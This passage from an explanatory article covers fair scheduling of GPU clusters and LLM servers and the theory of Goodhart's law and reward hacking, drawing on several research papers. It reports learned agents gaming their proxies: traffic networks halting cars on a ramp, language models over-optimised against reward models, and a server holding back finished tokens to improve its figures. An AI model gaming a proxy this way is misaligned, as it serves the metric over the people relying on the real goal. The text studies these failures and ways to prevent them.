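*Clairvoyant* (2026) gives a rule that moves a request to the front of the queue once it has waited more than three times the average wait of short requests. If short requests wait four seconds on average, a long one moves up after 12 seconds. This prevents a steady stream of short requests from blocking a long one forever. It also weakens the preference for short answers under heavy load, because when most requests have waited past the limit, most qualify for the front and predicted length has little effect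 on the order.

Datta and colleagues protect long prompts with longer deadlines. Their scheduler, VelServe, serves the shortest prompt first and gives each request a deadline of one second or three times its prefill time on an idle server, whichever is longer. A prompt that needs 30 seconds of prefill therefore has a 90-second deadline. If shorter prompts use two thirds of the server's prefill capacity, the long one gets the remaining third and finishes just in time. At higher loads it will probably be late. The rule also favours the provider, because a user who has waited 80 seconds still counts as well served.

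VelServe also leaves spare time in each decoding step, so that an unexpected delay doesn't make the next token late. On three models and a mixed workload, it could handle at least 2.4 times as many requests per second as the best alternative while keeping 90 per cent within their limits. In Datta and colleagues' tests, shortest-first order barely helped without the spare time, because slow steps still delayed everyone's tokens. With separate GPUs for prefill and decoding, VelServe more than doubled the share of requests served within their limits, to 35 per cent from 15 to 16 per cent with the alternatives, but most requests still exceeded them.

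### Fair shares between clients

None of these guards stops one client from sending far more requests than everyone else. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this with the Virtual Token Counter, which records how much service each client has received. The server gives priority to the client with the lowest count and updates the counts after every new token, so it doesn't need to predict answer lengths.

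The Virtual Token Counter raises the count of a client who rejoins the queue, so clients can't save up unused service for later. Without this rule, a client who had been away for an hour would return with a much lower count than everyone else and could take over the server until the count caught up.

The counters determine whose request goes next, so they don't have to leave the GPU idle. They can still reduce throughput if that request fits poorly with the current batch or the available memory. *Equinox* (2025), a successor, describes a tension between short waits for clients and high utilisation for the operator. It also argues that token counts measure fairness poorly, because two clients with equal counts can use very different amounts of computing if, for example, one sends many short requests and the other a few long ones. *Equinox* therefore keeps one counter for the user's experience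 and another for the resources used.

Adnan and colleagues' comparison by prompt length addresses a different kind of unfairness from unequal shares between clients. A server can give two clients equal shares while neglecting the long requests of both, or treat prompts of every length alike while giving one busy client most of its time.

### Training runs that get worse

Companies also share GPU clusters to train models, and a training run that goes on for too long can be a bigger waste than a slow one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that predicts what people will prefer. The score is a proxy for quality, and if training goes on for too long, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

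A scheduler that minimises completion time has no information about whether a training run has passed its best point. Under SRPT, a run that has passed that point gains priority as it continues because it has less work left, even though further training is making its model worse.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose that the scheduler should use the results of evaluations, which test the model on separate tasks during training. Their rule has three steps:

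1. After each evaluation, compare the score with the previous one. If it is lower, add one to a count of consecutive declines. Otherwise, reset the count to zero.
2. When an RLHF run has two declines in a row, stop it, free its GPUs and keep the best saved version of the model.
3. Let the existing scheduler decide which jobs should use the freed GPUs.

Stopping declining runs is important. Zhang and colleagues first tried giving them a lower priority, but the runs stayed in the system and mean completion time was 2.2 times as long as under their SRPT-like scheduler.

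#### The fastest rule was the most destructive

Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop in a simulator with 64 GPUs and 200 jobs, 80 per cent of which were RLHF runs. In about 60 per cent of those runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55 and 75 per cent of the way through and then fell. The rest kept improving to the end. The scheduler was not given labels to distinguish the two groups.

| Rule | Mean completion time (minutes) | GPU time spent after the best score | False alarms |
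|---|---|---|---|
| SRPT with estimated lengths | 1,124 | 34.5% | 0% |
| Also stop every RLHF run halfway | 622 | 14.9% | 64.5% |
| Also stop when training loss levels off | 1,093 | 32.4% | 24.7% |
| Also use EvalStop | 1,018 | 26.9% | 1.5% |

Stopping every RLHF run halfway cut the mean completion time by 45 per cent, far more than EvalStop did, so someone who judged the rules only by completion time would have chosen it. But it also ended every healthy run early and stopped the others before they reached their best score.

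The rule stops all RLHF runs, so it must stop all the healthy ones, but Zhang and colleagues describe the 64.5 per cent as the share of healthy RLHF runs that it stopped. The figure makes sense if the calculation also includes healthy jobs of other types, which the rule leaves alone. If so, EvalStop's 1.5 per cent corresponds to about 2.3 per cent of healthy RLHF runs, which is still low.

The rule based on training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, caught only 38 per cent of the declining runs. In the simulator, loss levelled off at a similar point whether or not a run was healthy. EvalStop caught 99 per cent because it used the score that fell in those runs.

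EvalStop saved less than one might expect from that success rate, because it often acted late. The simulator evaluated RLHF runs after every 15 per cent of training. If the best score came at the 60 per cent check, the second decline would come at 90 per cent, with only 10 per cent of the run left. Checking every 5 per cent reduced mean completion time by 22.8 per cent instead of 9.4, even after accounting for evaluation time. With checks every 30 per cent, there was almost no reduction.

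EvalStop also reduced completion time when Zhang and colleagues combined it with other schedulers. They report a reduction of 9 to 25 per cent in their abstract, but their results table includes a case of only 6.5 per cent.

#### Would it work on real runs?

All the training curves in these experiments were artificial. A run that declined had one peak and did not recover, and random errors in one evaluation were independent of those in the next. These conditions favour EvalStop, which looks for two declines in a row. A real model might get worse for a while and then improve, in which case EvalStop could end the run before its best result. Zhang and colleagues say that testing on real training records is the main missing step.

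The rule also becomes less reliable as the evaluation scores get noisier. At the highest noise level in the tests, it missed about 30 per cent of declining runs, and 19 per cent of the runs it stopped were healthy. Requiring more declines before stopping a run would avoid some false alarms, but at the usual evaluation interval, a rule that required four declines stopped at most two runs.

EvalStop also relies on the evaluation to measure what the customer wants. A customer may train a model for a skill that the standard tests do not cover, and accept lower scores on those tests. EvalStop would then free the GPUs by stopping a run that was going well.

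## When does optimising a proxy harder make the real goal worse?

EvalStop assumes that a training run has a best point, after which more training makes the model worse. A schedule can have a best point too. In the earlier example of a 10-hour job and 100 one-hour jobs, starting the long job at hour *k* gives a mean completion time of (1,110 − 9*k*)/101 hours, which falls steadily until *k* = 100. Whether the extra delay to the long job does any harm depends on what the owners want.

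Suppose, purely for illustration, that they want a low sum of squared completion times, because each extra hour of waiting bothers a user more than the one before. The long job takes *k* + 10 hours, *k* short jobs take one hour each, and the other 100 − *k* take 11 hours each. The sum of the squares is

(k + 10)² + k + 121(100 − k) = k² − 100k + 12,200

| Long job starts at hour | Mean completion time (hours) | Sum of squares |
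|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 12,200 |
| 25 | 8.8 | 10,325 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 9,700 |
| 75 | 4.3 | 10,325 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 12,200 |

Both the mean and the sum of squares improve until hour 50. After that, the mean keeps improving while the sum of squares gets worse, and by hour 100 the sum of squares has lost all its earlier gain. This pattern, in which the true goal first improves and then worsens as the proxy improves, is called a Goodhart curve.

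The turning point comes because each extra hour of delay adds more to the long job's squared time than the hour before. Each hour cuts the next short job's squared time by 120, from 121 to 1, but the amount it adds to the long job's rises from 21 at the start to 219 by the end.

With 1,000 short jobs instead of 100, hour 50 is still the best time to start the long job. But the schedule with the lowest mean now starts it at hour 1,000, and its sum of squares is more than eight times as high as when the long job starts at once. When there are more short jobs, a system can keep lowering the mean further after doing so has stopped being useful.

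The curve also depends on the goal. If the owners cared only about the slowest job, every delay after the first hour would make things worse, so there would be no early improvement.

### Four forms of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms.

Random error alone is enough to cause the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If a measure is the true goal plus noise, the highest score probably owes a good deal to luck. When the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, luck accounts on average for half of a high score's lead over the mean. This affects any search that tests many scheduling programs with a noisy measure and keeps the one that scores best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to overcome, because a designer can use Bayes' rule to work out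 how far to discount a high score. The result is usually disappointing rather than harmful, since the winner still tends to be better than average.

In the extremal form, optimisation reaches conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, putting off large jobs lowered Decima's mean completion time for batched jobs but raised it when jobs arrived continuously at high load. The Goodhart curve above similarly reverses at hour 50.

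The causal form of Goodhart's law arises when somebody changes the measure without changing whatever linked it to the goal. Spare capacity in a queue lowers average completion time and pleases users, but reordering the jobs lowers the average without adding capacity. Starvation can therefore be both extremal and causal, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the forms often occur together. The language-model server that improved its figures by holding back finished tokens is a more purely causal case, an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation.

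In the adversarial form, someone else with different goals responds to the measure, as users do when they split their jobs. Programs that exploit an evaluator are harder to classify. They benefit from something the designer overlooked, as a cheating user might, but a program that leaves out a line of code has no goal of its own. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about.

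The categories still help in choosing a fix. Testing each program several times reduces the noise in its score, but measuring a starving job's wait more precisely does not shorten the wait.

### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about incomplete proxies. In its model, the world has several attributes that compete for limited resources, and a person always prefers more of each. A machine optimises a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores the rest.

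If the machine settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could give up a little more of that attribute and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. The result may still be acceptable to the person. The main theorem says that the person's utility eventually falls below any chosen level if two conditions hold:

- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility is compact, which means closed and bounded.
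- At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh the gains.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. The condition is met if the utility from spending one more unit of resources on an attribute never rises, and shrinks towards zero, as the attribute grows. The proof also assumes that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and that each unit of increase in any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

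Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the others at 7, so utility is 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Utility then falls as the shift continues, to about 14 if the ignored attributes can't go below zero.

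#### Does a scheduler meet the conditions?

A scheduler that minimises mean completion time doesn't quite fit the model, because the mean includes the long job's wait. It gives an hour of that wait the same weight as an hour of any other job's, which may be too little. The theorem better fits a score that leaves something out completely. An average over finished jobs excludes a job that never starts, and goodput excludes a request that has already missed its time limit. Mean completion time also leaves out memory, energy and the quality of answers.

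The theorem also assumes that giving up some of one attribute always makes room for more of another. Whether this holds depends on the load. In the earlier example with a one-hour job every two hours, the short jobs can already start on arrival, so making the long job wait longer couldn't speed them up, and the theorem doesn't apply. The assumption is much more reasonable when short jobs fill the machine.

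How much can be lost also matters. A long job can wait indefinitely if short jobs keep arriving, but a cluster's energy use can't exceed what it draws with every machine at full power. If the owners can afford that much energy, the theorem doesn't predict a disaster.

### Can any proxy be safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

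Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the attic is worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the proxy counts clean rooms, much as mean completion time counts each job once. This proxy is unhackable because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 points, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5 points.

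Such proxies exist only because the robot has a limited set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose among all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such functions increase in different directions, some small change in the frequencies will raise one and lower the other.

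In the example with 101 jobs, the mean becomes hackable once the scheduler can randomise. If the scheduler must start the long job at a fixed whole hour from 0 to 50, a lower mean always comes with a lower sum of squares, so the mean is unhackable. Suppose it can also toss a coin to choose between hour 0 and hour 50. The coin toss gives an expected total completion time of 885 hours and an expected sum of squares of 10,950, compared with 930 hours and 10,600 for starting at hour 20. Switching from hour 20 to the coin toss therefore lowers the expected mean but raises the expected sum of squares, which is the real goal.

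*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the theorem, which says that a finite set of policies always has a useful unhackable proxy as long as the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line. A scheduler that chooses from a fixed list of rules has a finite set of policies. But the theorem guarantees only that some proxy is safe for that set, and it may not be mean completion time. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that exploit errors in a model of the world, which is a relevant risk for schedulers that train in simulators. It found no matching guarantee for finite sets in that case.

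Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, even if the loss is tiny and training would never lead from one policy to the other. They acknowledge that this conservative definition weakens their conclusion. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. This definition considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the scheduler already in use. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

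If we ignore the correlation requirement and assume the reference policy starts the long job at once, minimising the mean with 100 short jobs falls just outside the definition of hacking, because the sum of squares is 12,200 under both policies. With 1,000 short jobs, it is clearly hacking.

### Where the path turns

These definitions compare policies but don't describe how training moves between them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes that movement geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction.

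A simplified example has two coordinates, the numbers of large and small jobs run each day on a machine that is free for 12 hours. Large jobs take two hours, small jobs take one, and the proxy is the total number of jobs finished per day. From an idle machine, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add large and small jobs equally, until there are four of each and the machine is full. After that, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace a large job with two small ones.

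| | Idle | Machine just full | Small jobs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and small jobs per day | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 0 and 12 |
| Jobs finished (proxy) | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| True value if a large job is worth 3 small ones | 0 | 16 | 12 |
| True value if a large job is worth 1.5 small ones | 0 | 10 | 12 |

While the machine has spare time, raising the proxy improves the true value in both cases. Karwowski and colleagues show that this always happens inside the solid if the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees. The path has to turn when it reaches the boundary, which here is the 12-hour limit. The true value then falls if a large job is worth more than the two small ones that replace it.

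Comparing angles leads to the same result. The proxy's direction is 18 degrees from the perpendicular to the boundary. The true reward's direction is 27 degrees from the proxy's when a large job is worth three small ones, and 11 degrees when it is worth 1.5. The true reward falls after the turn if its angle from the proxy exceeds 18 degrees, which happens only in the first case.

A real problem has many boundaries, and the path turns at each one. After every turn, the proxy rises less per unit of distance. This makes the true reward more likely to fall as optimisation continues, though a fall is not inevitable.

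To see how often optimising a proxy harder lowers the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues built many small artificial environments, such as grids in which an agent moves towards a goal. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended each pair to make ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. The true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which suggests that the effect is common but not universal. But designers don't choose rewards at random, so the percentage may not apply to schedulers.

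#### Stopping early

If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, there is a safe place to stop. Training should end when

gain in proxy per unit of distance < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

For the 12-hour machine, the left-hand side is 1.41 while the machine has spare time and 0.45 once it is full. With θ at 27 degrees, the right-hand side is about 0.63, so training stops when the machine is just full. With θ at 11 degrees, the right-hand side is about 0.28, so training continues past that point.

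In the experiments, this rule prevented every Goodhart drop but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to protect against every true reward within the angle, including unlikely ones. If a large job is really worth 1.5 small ones but the designer can rule out only angles above 27 degrees, stopping gives a true value of 10 instead of 12. Measuring how often a policy takes each action in each state is also difficult in a large system. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a Goodhart drop is essential.

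### Cars that never merge

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when agents become more capable. In one simulation, cars join a busy road from an on-ramp. A neural network controls the acceleration of some cars, and the rest follow a standard model of human driving. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration, and the proxy replaces short commutes with high average velocity.

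Smaller networks learned to merge their cars, which slowed traffic on the main road slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average velocity rose because the cars on the main road, which outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. Average commute time also rose, because the people in the stopped cars never arrived.

Average velocity, used as a proxy, can be higher when one car stops than when every car keeps moving. If 20 cars all travel at 25 metres per second while one merges, the average is 25. If one car stops and the other 19 travel at 30, the average is 28.5. The stopped car's speed can't go below zero, so a longer wait doesn't lower the average any further. Mean completion time is a better proxy in this respect, since every extra hour of waiting adds to it.

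Once the networks reached a certain size, they switched abruptly from merging to stopping, and the proxy reward jumped while the true reward fell sharply. Tests of only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this change.

Pan and colleagues tried nine faulty proxies across traffic control, responses to a COVID outbreak, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. Five led to a policy with low true reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt. The other four proxies did not cause this problem. In the Atari game, for instance, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised the ordinary game score.

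Capabilities other than network size also mattered. With another proxy in the Atari game, longer training at first improved the true reward and then reduced it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy about the same but lowered the true reward.

Pan and colleagues checked correlations in four environments and found that agents exploited proxies that had a clear positive correlation with the true reward, even after training. The only proxy with a negative correlation was average velocity at the on-ramp. Proxies with very high correlations seemed safer, as none of them led to hacking.

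They also tested detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### Reward models for language models

Researchers have drawn Goodhart curves for language models too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of human judges. They then optimised language models against proxy reward models trained on its judgements. The gold score first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for the curve:

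gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here *d* measures how far the language model has moved from its starting version. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The score peaks when log *d* equals α/β − 1. When *d* reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak, the formula gives no gain over the starting version.

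The 2024 paper found a similar curve for methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. A correction for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, larger reward models and more data make the decline less steep. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues identified no explicit law for the effect of data. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

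### Rare, very large errors

Optimising a proxy further may also leave the true goal unchanged. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on how often the gap between the proxy and the goal is very large (the tail of the gap's distribution).

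Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the error has the same distribution, an answer that scores 10 has an average quality of 5, which is excellent. If the error is heavy-tailed, an error of 10 may be rare but still far more likely than a quality of 5, so an answer that scores 10 nearly always has ordinary quality and an enormous error.

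In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a common safeguard, which penalises a language model during training for moving too far from its starting version. If the reward's error is light-tailed, relaxing this penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true utility. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the starting model, despite the penalty. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they caution that future sources of reward might not.

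Heavy-tailed job sizes don't always cause heavy-tailed errors in a scheduler's score. But if the true goal penalises very long waits and the scheduling rule makes larger jobs wait longer, a few enormous jobs could account for most of the gap between the score and the goal. The goal and the error are also unlikely to be independent here, because the same delay affects both. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) presents a version of the theory that doesn't assume independence.

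Even a small error in a reward can greatly worsen performance on the real goal if an agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for an agent that has to pass through an intermediate stage to reach its goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but is possible only once every 50 steps, an average of two points per step. If the proxy gives five points for each step spent at the intermediate stage, the agent scores highest on the proxy by staying there and never reaching the goal. Adding a small bonus for busy machines to a scheduler's reward carries a similar risk if the scheduler can keep machines busy without finishing jobs.

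### When more optimisation does no harm

Optimising an incomplete proxy can be safe for a while, even under the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. They show that small steps improve true utility if the proxy contains the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources, and if the machine doesn't waste the resources it takes from the other attributes. Larger steps can change which attributes those are. In the 101-job example, the harm from delaying the long job is small relative to the time saved for the short jobs during the first few hours of delay, but not after that.

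An inefficient starting point also helps. While the 12-hour machine had spare time, it could run more jobs of both kinds. Decima had similar room for improvement on the Alibaba log.

Optimising a proxy is also safe when the proxy is close to the true goal everywhere. If the two scores never differ by more than one point, the policy with the best proxy score is at most two points below the best possible true score. A reader uses this argument to object to Karwowski and colleagues' approach in a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the blog post that introduced their work. The reader says that standard examples of Goodhart's law involve proxies that seem accurate in familiar conditions and then fail completely in new ones.

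One of the researchers replied that the angle they use to compare two rewards weights all states and actions equally, including those that rarely occur under the current policy. Two rewards can therefore look close in practice and still be far apart by this measure. A computing centre that compared mean completion time with user satisfaction only in its first-come, first-served logs could easily set the angle θ too low, and early stopping would then no longer be guaranteed to protect user satisfaction.

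## How can the missing goals be built in?

Stopping training early can limit the damage from an incomplete objective, but it leaves the objective incomplete. Designers can also try to add the missing goals by replacing the plain average of the jobs' completion times with another way of combining them, adding terms to the reward, setting limits, or restricting the decisions the scheduler can make.

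### Giving long waits more weight

In a plain average, an extra hour counts the same whether a job has already waited one hour or a hundred. If the designer raises each completion time to a power greater than one before averaging, later hours count for more. In the earlier example with a 10-hour job and 100 one-hour jobs, the power largely determines when the long job runs.

| Power | Best hour to start the long job | Long job's completion time (hours) | Mean completion time (hours) |
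|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 21 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 10.5 |

Squared completion times are still easy to use as a reward. Under the plain average, the learner loses one point per hour for each job present. With squares, it loses 2*a* + 1 points over the next hour for a job that has been present for *a* hours, so it gets feedback every hour, provided that it knows how old each job is.

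Choosing the right power is harder. Squaring implies that one completion time of ten hours is as bad as a hundred of one hour, and cubing implies that it is as bad as a thousand. Operators may have a view on that, but probably not a precise one.

A percentile ignores how long the jobs beyond it take, although it seems a more direct way to protect the slowest jobs. If the short jobs go first, 100 of the 101 jobs finish within an hour of arriving, so the 99th percentile is one hour. If the long job goes first, the 99th percentile is 11 hours. A scheduler trained to minimise the 99th percentile would therefore put the long job last, and its score would be no worse if that job never ran. An average over the slowest few per cent of jobs would at least include the long job.

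#### α-fairness

Economists and network engineers use a family of objectives called α-fairness, in which the number α sets how much extra weight goes to whoever has least. According to *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018), Atkinson introduced the functions to rank income distributions, and Mo and Walrand defined the equivalent rule for sharing network bandwidth. If uᵢ is what party *i* receives, the aim, as *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) sets it out, is to maximise

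Σ uᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1

In the two-link network described earlier, one long flow shares each one-unit link with a short flow. The best rate for the long flow is 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)), and each short flow gets the rest of its link's capacity.

| α | Usual name | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Utilitarian (highest total) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | Proportional fairness | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
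| 2 | Minimum potential delay | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Infinite | Max-min fairness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

*A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) explains the last two names. When α is 2, the objective is to minimise the sum of 1/uᵢ, where 1/uᵢ is the time flow i needs to send one unit of data. Max-min fairness makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Every row gives an efficient allocation, one in which no flow could have more without another having less. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) describes raising α as moving along these efficient allocations, from the highest total to the most equal shares.

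For a scheduler, α-fairness is another way of writing the objectives based on powers of completion time. If a job's benefit is one divided by its completion time, setting α to 2 gives the mean completion time, and setting it to 3 gives the mean of the squares. If the benefit is the job's speed (its size divided by its completion time), setting α to 2 gives the mean slowdown. An α of 2 is fairly generous to the long flow in the network, but in the queue it is the objective that left the long job until last. The effect of a given α therefore depends on what the designer counts as each party's benefit.

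An α of 1 has the strongest theoretical justification, because it matches a solution that John Nash derived from axioms about bargaining. But *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* points out that the proof depends on a strong axiom that rules out comparing one party's benefit with another's. An operator makes such a comparison when judging that a week's delay to one user is worse than a minute's delay to another.

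#### The worst-off user

Another option is to group the jobs by user. The scheduler in *RLScheduler* normally learns to reduce the average bounded slowdown of all jobs. In one experiment, the researchers averaged the slowdown of each user's jobs separately and based the reward on the user with the highest average. They could not split this score into hourly penalties, so the scheduler received zero after each decision until the last job in a sequence, when it received the whole score.

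On a log from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, the worst-off user's average was 2,712 with this scheduler and 3,840 with the best of five fixed priority rules, with small jobs allowed to fill gaps in both cases. On the HPC2N log, the figures were 519 and 583. One HPC2N user had submitted about 40,000 jobs, against an average of 700 per user, so there were often hardly any other users to treat fairly.

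This result is promising, but the comparison did not include the same scheduler trained on the ordinary average, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new reward. The researchers also did not report how much worse the average over all jobs became, if at all. Even the improved figure for San Diego is very poor, equivalent to a user waiting seven and a half hours for every ten-second job.

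Averaging each user's jobs can also hide a very slow job, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. A user with 999 jobs that never wait and one job with a slowdown of 1,001 has an average slowdown of 2, and would look well served.

### Adding weighted terms

Many schedulers already combine several goals by adding them up. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) describes how Slurm, a scheduler in production use, ranks waiting jobs:

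priority = w₁ × time waited + w₂ × fair-share score + w₃ × job size + …

A user's fair-share score falls when they have recently used a lot of the machine, and administrators choose the weights. A designer can write a reward in the same way, but a weight has no fixed meaning.

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the quantities in the reward. Suppose a reward adds ten times the utilisation and subtracts the mean wait. If the program measures waits in hours, ten percentage points of utilisation are worth one hour of waiting. If somebody changes the program to use minutes, the same ten points are worth one minute, although the weight is still ten.

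A change in the workload can do the same thing without anyone editing the program. In the example with 101 jobs, delaying the 10-hour job by an hour makes it finish one hour later and the next short job finish ten hours earlier. If the designer adds a surcharge for every hour that a long job waits, any surcharge above nine points makes it best to start the 10-hour job at once, so a surcharge of ten works. Then a user submits a 100-hour job. Delaying that job by an hour lets the next short job finish 100 hours earlier, so the 100-hour job goes last unless the surcharge is raised above 99 points.

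In this example, no surcharge produces a compromise, such as starting the 10-hour job at hour 50. A surcharge penalises every hour of that job's delay equally, so the job goes last if the surcharge is below nine and first if it is above nine. Squaring the completion times does produce a compromise, because each hour of delay then adds a larger penalty than the one before.

#### Fractions

Fan, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Agent for Scheduling in HPC*, dealt with units by turning every term into a fraction. Their learned scheduler, DRAS, had this reward on a supercomputer meant mainly for large jobs:

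⅓ × (average wait of the chosen jobs ÷ longest wait in the queue) + ⅓ × (average size of the chosen jobs ÷ size of the machine) + ⅓ × (share of the machine in use)

The value of choosing a job now depends on the rest of the queue. Choosing a job that has waited ten hours earns the full third of a point if no other job has waited longer, but only a tenth of that if another has waited 100 hours. If every job had waited ten times as long, the reward would be the same. The first term therefore favours older jobs over newer ones but does not penalise long waits in themselves.

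Basing the reward on the wait itself instead of a fraction could have been worse, because the program would then have received more reward for leaving jobs waiting longer before choosing them.

#### Fairness scores

*A Reinforcement Learning-Driven Task Scheduling Algorithm for Multi-Tenant Distributed Systems* reports results for a scheduler whose reward includes a fairness term. It scored 0.94 on the fairness index described earlier, the highest of the methods compared, and stayed above 0.9 at three levels of load. But with 100 customers, the index would also be 0.94 if 94 of them had equal shares and the other six got nothing.

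Designers can let a learning system choose the weights, as *Learning to Score* does for an existing scheduler. But the learning system needs its own reward, and somebody still has to decide how much fairness should count in that reward.

### Setting a limit

Most operators would find it easier to say how long a job may wait than how many points an hour of waiting is worth. They could ask for the lowest mean completion time that keeps the long job's wait within 20 hours, for example. A standard way to train a system under such a limit uses a Lagrange multiplier, which works like a price:

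1. Train the scheduler with a price for each hour that the long job waits, starting at zero.
2. If the wait exceeds the limit, raise the price in proportion to the excess. If the wait is below the limit, lower the price, but never below zero.
3. Repeat with the new price.

The designer no longer has to guess the weight, which adjusts if the workload changes. If the limit is easy to meet, the weight falls to zero and the scheduler minimises only mean completion time.

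#### Why a limit on an average is weak

Suppose the scheduler finds the best schedule each time, and the penalty per hour of waiting rises by 0.06 points for every hour the long job waits beyond the 20-hour limit and falls by 0.06 points for every hour under it. With no penalty, the job waits 100 hours. That is 80 hours over the limit, so the penalty rises to 4.8 points. The job still waits 100 hours, so the penalty rises to 9.6. Delaying the job gains only nine points an hour, so the scheduler now starts it at once. The wait is then 20 hours under the limit, so the penalty drops to 8.4 and the job waits 100 hours again.

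From then on the pattern repeats every five rounds, with one wait of 100 hours and four of zero, so the average wait is exactly 20 hours. A single randomised policy could reach the same average by putting one long job in five, chosen at random, at the back of the queue. It would satisfy the limit and give the same mean completion time as if every long job had waited 20 hours.

A limit on every job's wait would prevent very long waits, but it may be impossible to meet. When more work arrives than the machine can do, some jobs will miss any fixed limit. The penalty for missing the limit then keeps rising until the mean completion time has almost no influence on the schedule.

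Some recent designs include the longest wait among their goals but don't guarantee a limit on it. *Two-Layer Evolutionary Scheduling for Machine Learning Jobs in Multi-Cluster Environments* (2026) uses the maximum weighted queuing time, where each job's wait is multiplied by its user's priority. A wait of ten hours at priority 5 counts as much as 50 hours at priority 1, so jobs from low-priority users can wait much longer before they affect the score. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) names bounded waits for all types of job as one of four design goals. It also notes that ranking jobs by remaining GPU time (duration multiplied by the number of GPUs) still puts large jobs at a disadvantage when many small ones arrive.

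#### Finish-time fairness

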